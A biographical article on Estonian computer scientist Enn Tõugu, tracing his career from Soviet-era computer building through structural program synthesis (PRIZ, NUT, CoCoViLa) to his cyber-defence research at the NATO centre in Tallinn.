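# Enn Tõugu (1935–2020): Estonian pioneer of knowledge-based programming

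## From engineer to leading Soviet computer scientist, 1935–1991

Enn Tõugu (20 May 1935 – 30 March 2020) was an Estonian computer scientist who spent much of his career on the problem of how a computer can work out a program from a description of what is known and what is wanted. He built such systems in Soviet Tallinn, held a chair in Stockholm in the 1990s, and later advised the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. After his death, Tallinn University of Technology called him the founder of Estonian computer science. Krayneva, Meriste and Sanborn, in their biographical study *Enn Tyugu* (2023), more cautiously count him among its pioneers.

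Tõugu is the Estonian spelling of his name. Soviet journals printed it in Cyrillic, which becomes Tyugu when converted back to the Latin alphabet, as in his entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical papers (*Tyugu, Ènn Kharal'dovich*). He kept that form for his English publications. One of these, *Computing and Computer Science in the Soviet Baltic Region* (2009), is a short history of events in which he took part. It supports the more cautious description, since by Tõugu's own account Ülo Kaasik had started teaching computing to mathematicians at the University of Tartu by the end of the 1950s, when Tõugu was still a mechanical engineer.

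### Deportation and training

Soviet authorities deported Tõugu's family to Siberia in 1941, when he was six. He returned alone in 1946. *Enn Tyugu: a Deported Estonian and a Soviet Academician* (2022) describes the deportation and his later interest in computers as two significant events in his life. It also notes that there is little research, from Soviet times or since, on what became of people from the deported nations.

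Tõugu entered higher education despite the deportation. His *Elulookirjeldus (CV)*, last revised in 2007, lists a 1958 degree in mechanical engineering from the Tallinn Polytechnic Institute and a job as a design engineer at the Tallinn excavator factory from 1956 to 1959. In 1959 he joined the Electrotechnical Research Institute in Tallinn and went to Leningrad to retrain. He stayed at the institute until 1976 and rose to head a laboratory.

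The retraining was part of a sudden change of policy. For much of the 1950s Soviet officials had dismissed cybernetics and computing as capitalist pseudoscience, although physicists and space engineers still used computers. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev decided that the defence and space industries urgently needed computer specialists, and institutes in Leningrad and Moscow put several hundred young physicists, mathematicians and engineers through a two-year course. Ten of the graduates were Estonian.

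The course list that Tõugu kept and published adds up to 1,623 hours of supervised work, including 314 hours on the design of digital computers, 270 on the design of analog computers and only 55 on programming. It included no logic or discrete mathematics, although the method he later became best known for rests on logic. He attributed the imbalance to his teachers, who knew little about programming. The course prepared him to build machines, and he qualified as a computer engineer in 1961.

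### STEM and the calculation of machining

Tõugu helped design and build STEM, the first minicomputer made in Estonia, which the Electrotechnical Research Institute produced between 1962 and 1964. He described it most fully in *Beginning of Computing in the Soviet Baltic Region*, a longer version of his history, but did not say there who had done which part of the work. STEM used 16-bit words and had a small magnetic-core working memory and a large read-only memory. The user typed questions and got answers on an electric typewriter. The arithmetic unit took up most of the space. Its logic consisted of ferrite-diode elements from a military factory in Leningrad, and Tõugu credited these with making the computer unusually reliable for its time.

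STEM's read-only memory held what Tõugu called a kind of database of metal-cutting parameters and operation times, which production engineers need to decide how a machine tool should cut a part and how long the job will take. The computer went to the Kirov (formerly Putilov) works in Leningrad. It stood in the technology department rather than in a computing centre, because it could run without the round-the-clock technical support that other computers of the day needed. Engineers used it for their calculations for many years. The Tallinn builders later made more computers of the same kind, from different components, for large aviation plants.

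Tõugu's first thesis, on computing optimal machining processes, came out of the same problem. It earned him the degree of candidate of sciences, roughly the Soviet equivalent of a PhD, in 1965. The group's first engineering applications were programs of this type that calculated cutting conditions and processing times for the Kirov works. At the end of the 1960s, he, Kalju Tinn and others built SMP, an environment for assembling programs from modules. It ran on the Minsk-22, a common civilian computer, and included a simple operating system for running jobs in batches. Tõugu regarded SMP as the start of software engineering research in Estonia because it came with a defined way of working and proper documentation.

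A lathe gives a simple illustration of why someone who wrote machining programs might want a different way of programming. When a shaft of diameter d millimetres turns n times a minute, the cutting speed in metres per minute is

v = πdn / 1000.

If the tool advances f millimetres with each turn, one pass along a length of L millimetres takes

t = L / (fn)

minutes. An engineer who knows the diameter and the right cutting speed gets n from the first formula and then t from the second. For a shaft 100 mm thick and 300 mm long, cut at 100 metres a minute with a feed of 0.3 mm, n is about 318 and the pass takes a little over three minutes. Another engineer may start from the time available and want to know the cutting speed that follows from it. The formulas are the same but the order of calculation is reversed, and an ordinary program has only one order built in. With two formulas this is a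 nuisance. With the hundreds that describe a whole machine, writing a separate program for every combination of known and unknown quantities is hopeless.

Tõugu's answer was the computational model, a set of variables and the relations for computing some of them from others. The model contains the formulas but leaves the order of computation open until someone asks a question. He published the paper "A computational problem solver" in 1971, and his thesis for the doctorate, the higher of the two Soviet degrees, applied computational models to the design of machines. He said he completed it in 1973 at the Leningrad Electrotechnical Institute; the Estonian Academy of Sciences' obituary gives both 1973 and 1974. The connection with manufacturing continued in the 1978 thesis of Ants Varjas, one of his first doctoral students, on computational models and their use in planning production processes.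 By then Tõugu's group was already working on PRIZ, the system that put computational models into practice.

### The Institute of Cybernetics

In 1976 Tõugu moved to the Institute of Cybernetics of the Estonian Academy of Sciences. The institute was founded in 1960, mainly thanks to Nikolai Alumäe, who needed computers for his research on the dynamics of thin shells, such as submarine hulls. In its first year the staff built Estonia's first digital computer, an M-3, to a design from Minsk, and made it considerably faster by replacing its magnetic drum with core memory. The institute grew almost continuously until the end of the Soviet Union and became the leading centre for computer science in the Soviet Baltic republics.

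Tõugu led its software department until 1991, according to Academia Europaea's *Enn Tõugu*, or until 1986, according to his own CV. Academia Europaea dates his professorship at the technical university in Tallinn from 1973, though the date is also given as 1978. Fifteen people earned candidate degrees under his supervision between 1977 and 1989, with theses on subjects ranging from databases and hydromechanical modelling to expert systems, which are programs that answer questions in one field by applying stored rules and facts. Engineers used the department's tools on large applications for the Elektrosila plant in Leningrad and a rocket engine plant in Dnepropetrovsk in the 1970s, and to design power semiconductors in Tallinn in the 1980s.

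Tõugu learned the logic missing from the Leningrad course through contact with logicians. The institute had close ties with a group of them around Nikolai Shanin at the Leningrad branch of the Academy's mathematical institute. One of the group, Grigori Mints, worked in Tallinn for ten years before becoming a professor at Stanford. He and Tõugu published together in 1982 on the rules behind structural synthesis, Tõugu's method of assembling programs by proof.

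Tõugu divided Soviet computing into two leagues. League A served the military and the defence industry, and it had the best computers and practically unlimited staff. League B, which included Estonia, had Minsk machines and later copies of IBM mainframes, but it was more open and had some freedom of research. Looking back, he thought the heads of the local institutes had been clever to choose league B, since it made contact with the West easier. Finnish computer scientists visited often, and Erik Sandewall of Linköping sent the source code of Interlisp, a programming tool then popular in artificial intelligence. The leading people from league A came to summer and winter schools at Estonian resorts.

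Hardware was the weak point. At the end of the 1970s the institute obtained almost 11 million rubles for an Elbrus-1, a new Soviet supercomputer due in 1979 or 1980. It became operational in 1987, and by then the institute had workstations that were faster at simple arithmetic on short numbers.

### START

A better chance of resources came from Japan. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme with an expected budget of $850 million to build a new kind of computer centred on artificial intelligence. According to Wolcott's dissertation *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), for which Tõugu was one of the sources, Tõugu, Aleksandr Narin'yani of Novosibirsk and Viktor Bryabrin of Moscow began discussing a Soviet counterpart early in 1983. They soon brought in Vadim Kotov, also of Novosibirsk, who designed parallel computers and had influence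 with Guriy Marchuk, chairman of the State Committee on Science and Technology. The four spent much of that summer at the committee's Moscow headquarters, drafting a proposal.

The founders wanted a small project. Earlier national computing programmes had fallen short of their promises, and Soviet industry could not make the components needed to compete in supercomputers. A large project would also have needed military money, which in their view meant more bureaucracy and less freedom. Guriy Marchuk tried to widen the plan and brought in directors of other institutes and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, but the founders kept promoting their own research portion, and the industrial portion never became viable. They set up the project as a temporary scientific-technical collective, a legal form the government had only just created, with a fixed life of three years. The founding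 document still needed 121 signatures. START began work on 1 April 1985.

START's official purpose was to develop and test elements of a fifth-generation computer. The comparison with Japan was partly salesmanship, and Wolcott found that the organisers used it because it carried weight with policy-makers. Tõugu wrote that the initiators' aim was "obviously to get better resources for testing their ideas", which in his case were ideas in artificial intelligence. He also described START as completely open, unlike several similar Soviet projects. But Alexander Marchuk (2011), a deputy leader of the project who wrote warmly of it, recalled in *The START Project* that the working group that drew up the concept, including Tõugu, spent a month in complete isolation for security reasons. The authorities then classified its report.

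Between 200 and 300 people took part, about thirty of them in Tallinn. Tõugu was deputy director from 1986 to 1989. The Novosibirsk teams produced most of the hardware, including the MARS parallel computers. The Moscow group wrote software, largely for personal computers. Tõugu's department worked on program synthesis, object-oriented programming tools and a workstation. Every January the participants met for two weeks in Ivanteevka, near Moscow, to report on their work and revise their plans. They had meant to base the workstation on a design from Tallinn, but after a joint evaluation they chose the Kronos, a 32-bit processor that students at Novosibirsk State University had designed.

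Tallinn's two main results were the PIRS workstation and NUT. PIRS combined the Kronos processor with a version of Unix, a C compiler and a windowing system. NUT was a programming environment written in C and a successor to PRIZ. START presented both to a state commission on schedule at the end of the three years, along with other results, including a working four-processor MARS-T, two languages and a set of compilers.

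Plans for production followed, including Kronos computers on board aircraft and spacecraft, but most came to nothing. Marchuk blames the economic and political collapse of the late 1980s, which is a fair explanation of why factories did not take up the machines. But START had also been loosely organized from early on. Its founders had hoped to join their research into a single system, but in Wolcott's judgement they produced something closer to a collection of separate projects, most of which continued work that had been under way for years. Three years was probably too short to do much more. The loose structure may even have helped Tõugu, because NUT did not depend on the rest of START. It moved to other workstations and to personal computers, where engineers used it to simulate hydraulic systems and the radar coverage of Estonia. In Novosibirsk, several of the laboratories became a new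 Institute of Informatics Systems.

### Offices, prizes and outward loyalty

By the time of START, Tõugu also held official posts in Soviet science. The Estonian Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1981, and from 1985 to 1991 he was academician-secretary of its branch for informatics and engineering. From 1987 he chaired the republic's Union of Engineering Societies. Between 1989 and 1991, during Gorbachev's political reforms, he was deputy chairman of the Soviet parliament's subcommittee on informatics.

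He received the state prize of the Estonian republic in 1967, the Order of the Badge of Honour in 1985 and the state prize of the USSR in 1987. He listed both prizes in his CV without naming the work they rewarded. The 1967 prize may have been for STEM and the machining programs, which he had completed by then. The Soviet prize came before START had delivered its results, so it was more likely for his earlier work on program synthesis.

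Krayneva and colleagues use the idea of "soviet subjectivity" to explain how a deported child came to hold such positions. On their account, people who had lived through war, deportation and the loss of Estonian independence adapted by showing outward loyalty to the state and its ideology, as a cover for a "personal core" and a private life. They argue that this loyalty, together with ability and perseverance, allowed Tõugu to reach a very high professional level. As evidence they cite the events he had to adapt to, his part in software projects for the national economy, and his contacts with the leading Soviet research centres, which helped keep up the theoretical standard of his work.

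Tõugu's offices and medals fit the first half of this argument well. His career is weaker evidence for the second half, because a convinced supporter of the system could have held the same posts. His own remarks suggest some distance from the system. He wrote about the Soviet state mainly as a source of computers and money, or as an obstacle to getting them, and he praised Estonia's position for its openness to the West and its distance from the military. But he wrote this long after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when it was easy to say such things.

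State funding for the institute collapsed along with the Soviet Union. Banks and other fast-growing firms hired away many of its specialists, and some established researchers went abroad, including Tõugu, who took up a chair in Stockholm in 1992.

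## Deriving programs from descriptions: structural synthesis and PRIZ

Repetitive work led Tõugu to program synthesis. In Tõugu (1970), *A Modular Programming System for the Minsk-22 Computer*, a general description of SMP, he explained that he and his colleagues had spent years reprogramming the same engineering algorithms with small changes. They wanted the computer to store as many as possible of the relations and algorithms they had already described, in a form that any new program could use. Such reuse saved a good deal of work even before any synthesis. With SMP, the group wrote about 24,000 instructions for a specialised computer, the STEM-2, and had them running in roughly a year.

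In SMP, the programmer usually still listed the steps of a calculation, but for some problems it was already enough to name a computational model, the known variables and the wanted ones. A planning program then worked out the order of the steps. Tõugu's example was part of an electrical circuit with three branches. Each branch has a voltage, a current and a resistance related by Ohm's law, and the three currents add up to zero. These nine variables and four relations are enough to determine which values follow from which others. The whole circuit can also serve as a single relation in a larger model.

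Structural synthesis treated this planning as a problem of logic. Tõugu presented it at a conference in Urgench, Uzbekistan, in September 1979, and his paper appeared in the proceedings as *The structural synthesis of programs* (1981). Wikipedia's *Structural synthesis of programs* traces the idea to George Pólya's book on solving mathematical problems.

### From relations to a program

Cooke, Kreinovich and Starks, in *ALPS*, explain the method with a triangle. Call its sides a, b and c and the angles opposite them A, B and C. Suppose an engineer has measured a = 8, b = 5 and A = 53.13° and wants to know C. Two relations are enough:

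a / sin A = b / sin B

A + B + C = 180°

The first step is to turn the relations into statements about what is computable from what. If all the values in an equation but one are known, one can in general solve it for the last. The angle sum therefore gives three statements and the sine rule, for this pair of sides, gives four. The engineer's question needs one of each:

(1) a ∧ b ∧ A → B

(2) A ∧ B → C

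The sign ∧ means "and". Each letter in these statements stands for the claim that a value of that quantity is available. Statement (1) therefore means that anyone who has a, b and A can get B. Each statement also has an attached function that computes the value. The function is B = arcsin(b sin A / a) for (1) and C = 180° − A − B for (2).

The question now becomes a theorem, a ∧ b ∧ A → C, and the proof is short:

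1. Assume that a, b and A are available.
2. Then B is available, by statement (1).
3. Since A and B are both available, so is C, by statement (2).
4. Hence a ∧ b ∧ A → C.

To get the program, one replaces each use of a statement by a call to its function:

C = 180° − A − arcsin(b sin A / a).

The sine of 53.13° is 0.8, so sin B = 5 × 0.8 / 8 = 0.5. This gives B = 30° and C = 96.87°. The proof does not depend on these numbers, so the engineer can run the same program on other measurements.

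Finding the proof is easy for statements of this kind. Cooke and colleagues describe a "wave" search, which marks the known variables, looks for statements whose conditions are all marked, marks their conclusions and repeats. If we include every form of the sine and cosine rules, a triangle has 27 statements. The first pass then marks B and, by the cosine rule, the side c, and the second pass marks C. The proof above does not use c, so the program does not compute it. Every pass either marks something new or ends the search, so there can never be many more passes than variables. PRIZ used a more complicated method that was even faster.

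The proof uses intuitionistic propositional logic, in which a proof that something holds also supplies a way to construct it. Classical logic is unsuitable because it has a theorem that intuitionistic logic lacks: for any two statements X and Y, either X → Y or Y → X. Read as a claim about computing, this would mean that one of any two quantities can always be computed from the other, with no indication of which or how. In *Extensions of Structural Synthesis of Programs*, Uustalu places the method within the Curry–Howard correspondence, a general match between proofs and programs that also underlies a lot of later work in computer science.

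### What the proof takes on trust

Now suppose the engineer measures a = 5, b = 8 and A = 30°. The theorem, proof and program are the same as before. But this time sin B = 8 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.8, and two angles in a triangle can have that sine, 53.13° and 126.87°. Both fit the measurements. The first makes C equal to 96.87° and the third side about 9.93, while the second makes C equal to 23.13° and the third side about 3.93. The arcsine function returns the smaller angle, so the program gives C as 96.87° and doesn't report the other triangle. PRIZ itself had a built-in solver for equations with one unknown, based on Newton's method. The answer from such a solver can depend on where the search starts.

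The proof is still valid because it shows only that a value of B is available. The statements cannot express that there are two values, or that one of them is wrong for the part on the engineer's bench. According to Wikipedia, structural synthesis assumes that programmers have implemented the ready-made pieces correctly and does not check them. A careful programmer could write a function that returns both angles or asks the user to choose, but the synthesis does not require it.

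The method also fails to find a proof for some values that can be computed. Cooke and colleagues give the example of y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₁ − y₂ = 2, which together have exactly one solution, y₁ = 1.5 and y₂ = −0.5. But each equation by itself gives only the statements y₁ → y₂ and y₂ → y₁, so the method can't start unless one of the values is known. PRIZ had special procedures that looked for groups of two or three equations with as many unknowns. Cooke and colleagues found these often helpful but "rather ad hoc", and proposed a new logic to handle such cases in general. In engineering practice, this gap is probably more serious than the ambiguous triangle, because simultaneous equations are so common.

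### Subtasks

The statements considered so far can produce only a straight sequence of function calls. A loop or an integral needs a function that takes another program as its input. Tõugu's method handles this with a subtask, which is a statement nested inside another:

(u → v) ∧ x → y

It means that someone who has a program for computing v from u, and a value of x, can compute y. For an integral, u might be a point on the horizontal axis, v the height of a curve at that point, x the right-hand end of the interval and y the area under the curve. The integration routine works for any curve, but it needs a program for the height, which it runs many times with different values of u.

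To use such a statement, the synthesizer assumes that u is available and tries to prove v. If it succeeds, this smaller proof gives a program g for the height. The synthesizer then drops the assumption, proves x from what is known, and concludes y. If F is the integration routine, the resulting program is y = F(g, x).

Loops work in the same way. Wikipedia's example is

(state → nextState) ∧ initialState → result,

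which describes a simulation. A programmer writes the general loop once, and the synthesizer finds the program for a single step, which depends on the machine or circuit under study. In this way programmers can supply any control structure they need. The synthesizer never invents a loop of its own.

Subtasks can also depend on each other. Lomp (1985), in *Implementation of Program Synthesis in PROLOG*, a paper in Russian, works through a double integral of a function f(x, y). The inner integration needs a program that computes f from x, but f requires y as well, and y is available only inside the outer integration. The synthesizer must therefore solve the inner subtask in the context of the outer one. The program it derives is, in simplified notation,

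integrate(y ↦ integrate(x ↦ f(x, y), p), q),

where p and q are the upper limits and the arrow ↦ marks the variable that changes during each integration.

The same thing happens in office work. In *Structural Synthesis of Data Processing Programs*, Laurinskas and Taucaite (1990) use the example of the "thirteenth salary", an annual bonus calculated from an employee's record and average monthly pay. The averaging function needs a program that looks up the salary for a given month, and this program needs the employee's name from outside. The method can derive the bonus for one named employee. But they point out that in such a model one cannot even formulate a request for all employees whose record is below a certain value, together with their bonuses. That requires operations on whole tables, which they added from database theory.

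Searching with subtasks takes much more computation. Without them, a marked variable stays marked, and the search only moves forward. Subtasks make the provability of a goal depend on the temporary assumptions in force, so the synthesizer may have to try the same goal again under different ones. If subtasks can assume 20 variables, there are more than a million possible combinations. Most problems will involve only a few of these, but this is not guaranteed.

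Lomp ran into a related difficulty when translating PRIZ problems into PROLOG, a programming language based on logic. The PROLOG interpreter did not store the results of subtasks it had already solved, so it solved them again each time they came up, and the work grew exponentially. It could also loop between x → y and y → x. Lomp's remedy was to check for loops and to store both successes and failures. One stored result can settle several later questions, because a goal that is solvable from x and y is still solvable when w is also known, and a goal that is not solvable from x and y is not solvable from x alone.

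### The results of Mints and Tõugu

By the time of the Urgench conference, Tõugu had a method that worked, but it still needed a proper foundation in logic. He and the Leningrad logician Grigori Mints provided one in two papers. In *Justification of the structural synthesis of programs* (1982), they restated the rules for deriving programs and justified them in logic. *The completeness of structural synthesis rules* (1982), which they had submitted on 31 December 1980, addresses whether the rules miss anything.

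Matskin, Komorowski and Krogstie give the three rules in *Partial Deduction in the Framework of Structural Synthesis of Programs*. One applies a statement whose conditions are already proved, another drops an assumption at the end of a proof, and the third applies a statement with subtasks. The rules are complete, meaning that any goal that follows from the statements in intuitionistic logic has a proof using only these rules. A failed search therefore means that the description is insufficient and that the engineer has to add a relation or another known value.

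In *The programming system PRIZ*, first published in 1988, Mints and Tõugu claimed that PRIZ has "the deductive power of the intuitionistic propositional calculus". This is a strong claim because PRIZ works with only a few simple kinds of statement, with no "or" and no "not". Matskin and colleagues call the equivalence somewhat surprising. They also report an experiment in which a system based on the rules automatically proved every intuitionistic propositional theorem in a published collection of about 100.

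The claim is about logic, however, and supports only limited conclusions about programming. Propositional logic treats "B is available" as a single unit and does not represent its internal structure, so even a perfect prover for this logic would find nothing wrong with the second triangle.

### Comparison with full specifications

Other researchers had been deriving programs from proofs since the late 1960s. According to Wikipedia, Cordell Green developed the first program synthesizer in 1969, and at about the same time Robert Constable, Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger explained how to use formal logic to synthesize programs. In this tradition the specification describes the result itself. A specification for sorting, for example, requires the output to contain the same items as the input, with no item larger than the one after it. A program extracted from a proof of this is certain to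 sort if the specification and the prover are correct. A proof by mathematical induction turns into a recursive program, one that calls itself on smaller cases, so the proof can yield repetition that nobody has programmed in advance.

Structural synthesis gives no such assurance. A statement such as "list → sortedList" means only that a function with that description exists. If the function sorts wrongly, so will every program that contains it. A full specification of the triangle problem would also have revealed the ambiguity, because an attempt to prove that C has only one possible value would fail for the second set of measurements.

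But the prover would need to reason about real numbers and sines, and such reasoning is in general very hard to automate. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, shows that for a simple language in which one can write any computable function, deciding whether a synthesis problem has a solution is complete for Σ⁰₃, the third level of a standard scale of unsolvable problems. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve, is only at the first level. Kim's result applies to the general problem. Many individual specifications are manageable, and researchers often restrict the task, for example by requiring the program to be correct only on a finite set of examples. By contrast, Matskin and Tõugu, in *Strategies of structural synthesis of programs*, describe the logic of structural synthesis as decidable, so a search can always end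 with either a proof or the conclusion that none exists.

The choice between structural synthesis and a full specification depends on which part of the problem is hard. The formulas for cutting metal were already in engineering handbooks, and Tõugu's users would have gained little from proving them again. They needed to put hundreds of formulas in the right order for each new question. Structural synthesis did this with little enough computation for the computers of the time. When the individual function is the hard part, as in a new sorting algorithm, structural synthesis offers little, and a full specification may be worth the effort.

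### UTOPIST and the use of PRIZ

Engineers described their problems in UTOPIST, a language that Tõugu and M. A. Männisalu introduced in 1974, and PRIZ translated the descriptions into logical statements for them. For the triangle, a user would give the sides, angles and equations once, and afterwards name only the known and wanted values. Users could also combine synthesis with conventional programming, which was useful when a description did not lead to a complete program. Lomp estimated that one construct of the PRIZ input language generally corresponded to hundreds or thousands of constructs in PROLOG, too many to translate by hand.

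Much of this economy came from building large descriptions out of small ones. Matskin and colleagues give an example in the language of NUT, the successor to PRIZ. They describe a NAND gate, an electronic component that gives "false" only when both its inputs are "true", as an AND gate with its output connected to an inverter. The system turns this description into ten logical statements, eight of which just copy a value from one end of a connection to the other, and derives the program inv(and(in1, in2)). They also report that users of the method had developed specifications with thousands of variables.

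PRIZ most likely dates from the 1970s, though sources disagree. Lavrov (1986), in *Problem solving based on knowledge representation and program synthesis*, dates it to the first half of the 1960s, and Wikipedia to the 1980s. Lavrov was probably thinking of earlier work by the same group, since even SMP had its first version only in 1966. The 1980s are too late, because Tõugu published a paper on a programming system with automatic synthesis in 1977, and a book-length manual by M. Kahro, A. Kalja and Tõugu followed in 1981. The manual was for the ES computers, the Soviet copies of IBM mainframes. A version called MicroPRIZ came later.

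It is harder to establish how much engineers used PRIZ. Tõugu's history of Baltic computing lists the industrial work of the 1970s and 1980s under SMP, PRIZ and their successors together, without identifying the system used for each job. The dates suggest that engineers used PRIZ for at least some of this work. The history gives no figures for the programming time saved. Within computer science, the group tried its methods on a wide range of problems, including parallel programs, dialogue with databases and compiler construction.

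PRIZ also influenced some work outside Tallinn. Lavrov, who worked at the Institute of Theoretical Astronomy in Leningrad, called it "very interesting" and acknowledged that it had inspired many aspects of his own system, SPORA. His group wrote the first version of SPORA between 1977 and 1982, partly in the assembly language of the BESM-6, a machine from Tõugu's better-equipped league A. Like PRIZ, SPORA translated a problem into a theorem, looked for a proof and extracted a program from it, but it kept the abstract description of a field separate from the procedures and data that supported it.

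Tõugu set out his approach at length in *Kontseptual'noe programmirovanie* ("Conceptual Programming"), which Nauka published in Moscow in 1984. Turing Institute Press and Addison-Wesley published the 243-page English translation, *Knowledge-based programming*, in 1988 as part of a series of tutorials on knowledge engineering. The new title was closer to the vocabulary of Western artificial intelligence, where expert systems had made "knowledge" a fashionable word. The translation gave Western readers a full account of his work about four years before he moved to Stockholm.

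## Stockholm, Tallinn and artificial intelligence for cyber defence, 1992–2011

Tõugu was professor of software engineering at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, from 1 January 1992 until 2000. According to his *Elulookirjeldus (CV)*, he was also a senior researcher at the Institute of Cybernetics in Tallinn throughout those years. Krayneva et al. mention his joint European projects with Estonian colleagues. From 1998 to 2000 he was president of the Estonian Information Technology Society.

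Most of his Stockholm papers continue the work on structural synthesis and NUT. He also edited a 1994 volume on constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general procedure finds one. The volume appeared in a NATO series of scientific books, more than a decade before he worked for a NATO centre.

Tarmo Uustalu, who completed his doctorate in 1998, is probably the best known of Tõugu's students at KTH. His thesis dealt with logics that have rules for least and greatest fixpoints. Least fixpoints describe data built up by repetition, such as lists, and greatest fixpoints describe processes that may never end, such as a stream of measurements. A synthesizer based on such a logic could in principle construct its own loops, which structural synthesis could not, but finding a proof becomes harder. Another student, Yuexiao Zhao, wrote a thesis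 on software for elderly people and worked with Tõugu on a web browser that would adapt to older users.

In September 1996 Tõugu stood for president of Estonia as an independent, at the suggestion of colleagues at two Tallinn universities and with the support of the Coalition Party. He won 47 of the 372 votes in the electoral college and came fourth of five. Lennart Meri won re-election in the second round.

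### NUT and CoCoViLa

NUT combined the computational models of PRIZ with object-oriented programming, in which a class is a template for things of one kind, such as pumps, and contains both their data and the operations on them. A NUT class could also contain relations between its variables, and the synthesizer used the class as a specification. By 1997 users could program by drawing a diagram of the model. In 1998 Tõugu and two colleagues described NUTS, a version for several computers working together.

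He and M. Addibpour applied NUT to the control of a steam boiler in 1996. Their paper appeared in a book in which many groups solved the same problem, so readers could compare the methods. The program has to keep the amount of water in the boiler between two limits by switching pumps on and off, even when some of the instruments fail. A simple version of the main relation is

q₂ = q₁ + (p − s)Δt,

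where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of water at the start and end of a control cycle, p is the rate at which the pumps deliver water, s is the rate at which it leaves as steam, and Δt is the length of the cycle. If the boiler starts with 500 litres, gains 15 litres a second and loses 10, it holds 525 litres after five seconds. While the water gauge works, the program can use this relation to check it. If the gauge breaks, the relation gives an estimate of the level. A computational model suits the problem because it leaves open which values come from instruments and which from calculation.

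Tõugu returned to Tallinn in 2000 as professor of information technology at the Estonian Business School, a post he held until 2005 according to Academia Europaea. In 2005 he also became principal researcher at the Institute of Cybernetics, by then part of Tallinn University of Technology. His group there built CoCoViLa, short for "compiler-compiler for visual languages". Unlike NUT, which required engineers to learn its own programming language, CoCoViLa worked with Java, which many programmers already knew, and let them design a new visual language for each field.

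A programmer first used the Class Editor to define the parts of the language, such as the components of a hydraulic system, and gave each part a toolbar picture and a Java class. An engineer then used the Scheme Editor to draw a particular system from these parts and ask for a result. *Visual tool for generative programming* (Grigorenko, Saabas and Tyugu, 2005) calls the description attached to a class a metainterface. The metainterface specifies what the class can compute and from which inputs, and the programmer can write the rest of the class as ordinary Java.

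Web services gave structural synthesis another use. A web service is a program that other programs can call over the internet, and like a function in PRIZ it turns certain inputs into certain outputs. Suppose one service finds a person's address from an identity number and another finds the nearest clinic from an address:

identityNumber → address

address → clinic

A synthesizer can join them into a new service that finds the clinic from the identity number. Sven Lämmermann's 2002 doctoral thesis at KTH, supervised by Tõugu, was on composing services in this way while a system is running. Tõugu and Mihhail Matskin later worked on services that need other services as inputs, the equivalent of subtasks. For instance, a service that finds the cheapest offer needs to get a price from each supplier. The method relied on components working as described, just as it had in PRIZ, but the risk was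 greater because an outside company can change or withdraw its service without warning.

Tõugu's interests were also broadening to artificial intelligence as a whole. His textbook *Algorithms and Architectures of Artificial Intelligence* (2007), written for software developers as well as students, covers methods of search, learning, problem solving and decision making that were mature enough to be presented as algorithms or standard designs. Between 2003 and 2006 he had published a series of papers on dividing a large body of knowledge into modules that a computer can combine. He soon applied both lines of work to security.

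### The 2007 attacks and CCDCOE

Tõugu took an early interest in cyber conflict. In November 1999 he and Peeter Lorents published a magazine article in Estonian on information war as "a new face of the war".

Estonia came under cyber attack for 22 days in April and May 2007, during a dispute over the removal of a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn. The targets included the government, banks and the media. Many of the attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with so many requests that ordinary users cannot reach it. The prevailing view is that the attackers were politically motivated hackers who supported the Russian government's policy. Estonia coped fairly well, but the attacks showed how much harm a small country with many online services could suffer.

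The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) opened in Tallinn the following year. It is an international military organisation outside NATO's command structure that works to improve cyber defence and information sharing among NATO members and their partners. CCDCOE's *3rd International Conference on Cyber Conflict Agenda available* (2011) lists eight sponsoring nations, including Estonia, Germany and Spain. In a 2012 abstract on Academia Europaea's website, Tõugu gave the number as ten. He also mentioned the new international master's programme in cyber security at Tallinn University of Technology, and said the field needed lawyers, social scientists and economists as well as programmers.

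Tõugu was the centre's scientist-adviser. The Estonian Academy of Sciences dates the post to 2008–2012, while Academia Europaea says he was there from 2007, before the centre formally existed, so he may have helped to prepare it. Krayneva and colleagues write that he combined work at the centre with his university post until he retired in 2016, so he probably stayed involved after his formal appointment ended.

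### Choosing security measures within a budget

One of the first security problems he worked on was how an organisation should spend a limited budget. He worked with Jüri Kivimaa, a specialist in the costs of computer security whose doctoral supervisor was Lorents, and Andres Ojamaa of the Institute of Cybernetics. They started from graded security, in which the level of protection depends on how much is at stake. *Graded Security Expert System* (2009) notes that nuclear waste depositories and other high-risk sites had long used graded measures.

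A security standard usually prescribes a minimum level for each kind of measure. This is easy to check, but it does not help a manager who cannot afford every minimum or has money left over. In *Pareto-Optimal Situation Analysis for Selection of Security Measures* (2008), the three therefore looked for Pareto-optimal selections, meaning no other selection gives more security for the same money or less.

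In a small invented example, an organisation can choose among three measures, each at level 0, 1 or 2. Level 0 costs nothing and adds nothing to security. Experts have scored each of the other levels for its contribution to security.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | cost 1, score 20 | cost 3, score 35 |
| Backup | cost 1, score 15 | cost 2, score 25 |
| Staff training | cost 2, score 20 | cost 4, score 30 |

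The group used dynamic programming, which builds up the best selection one measure at a time. The program first finds the best score for every budget using access control alone. With a budget of 3, this is 35. It then adds backup and compares the ways of dividing each budget between the two. Level 1 access control and level 2 backup together cost 3 and score 45, so the program keeps this pair and discards the other combinations that cost 3. Finally, it adds training in the same way. The best scores for budgets from 0 to 5 are then 0, 20, 35, 45, 55 and 65.

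These points form a curve on a graph, and a manager chooses a point from it. The manager can also use the curve to see how much a rigid rule lowers the score. With a budget of 5, the best selection is level 1 access control, level 2 backup and level 1 training, which scores 65. If a standard requires level 2 access control, the organisation can reach only 60 with the same budget.

With three measures, one could try all 27 combinations. Nine measures at four levels each have 262,144 combinations, but for a budget of 100 units dynamic programming needs only a few thousand comparisons. The group used CoCoViLa to build the method into a prototype hybrid expert system, which combined stored expert knowledge with this calculation. It gave quick answers for types of information system that the experts had already described.

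The group called their analysis coarse-grained, and its results can be no better than the experts' scores. Adding scores together, as in the example, also lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another, but an attacker looks for the weakest point. Excellent backups do nothing to stop someone from stealing data through poor access control. An organisation could set a minimum level for each measure and optimize only above it, but this would bring back some of the hard constraints that the method was meant to relax. Even so, a manager with a fixed budget was probably better off with rough scores and a clear view of the trade-offs than with a checklist alone.

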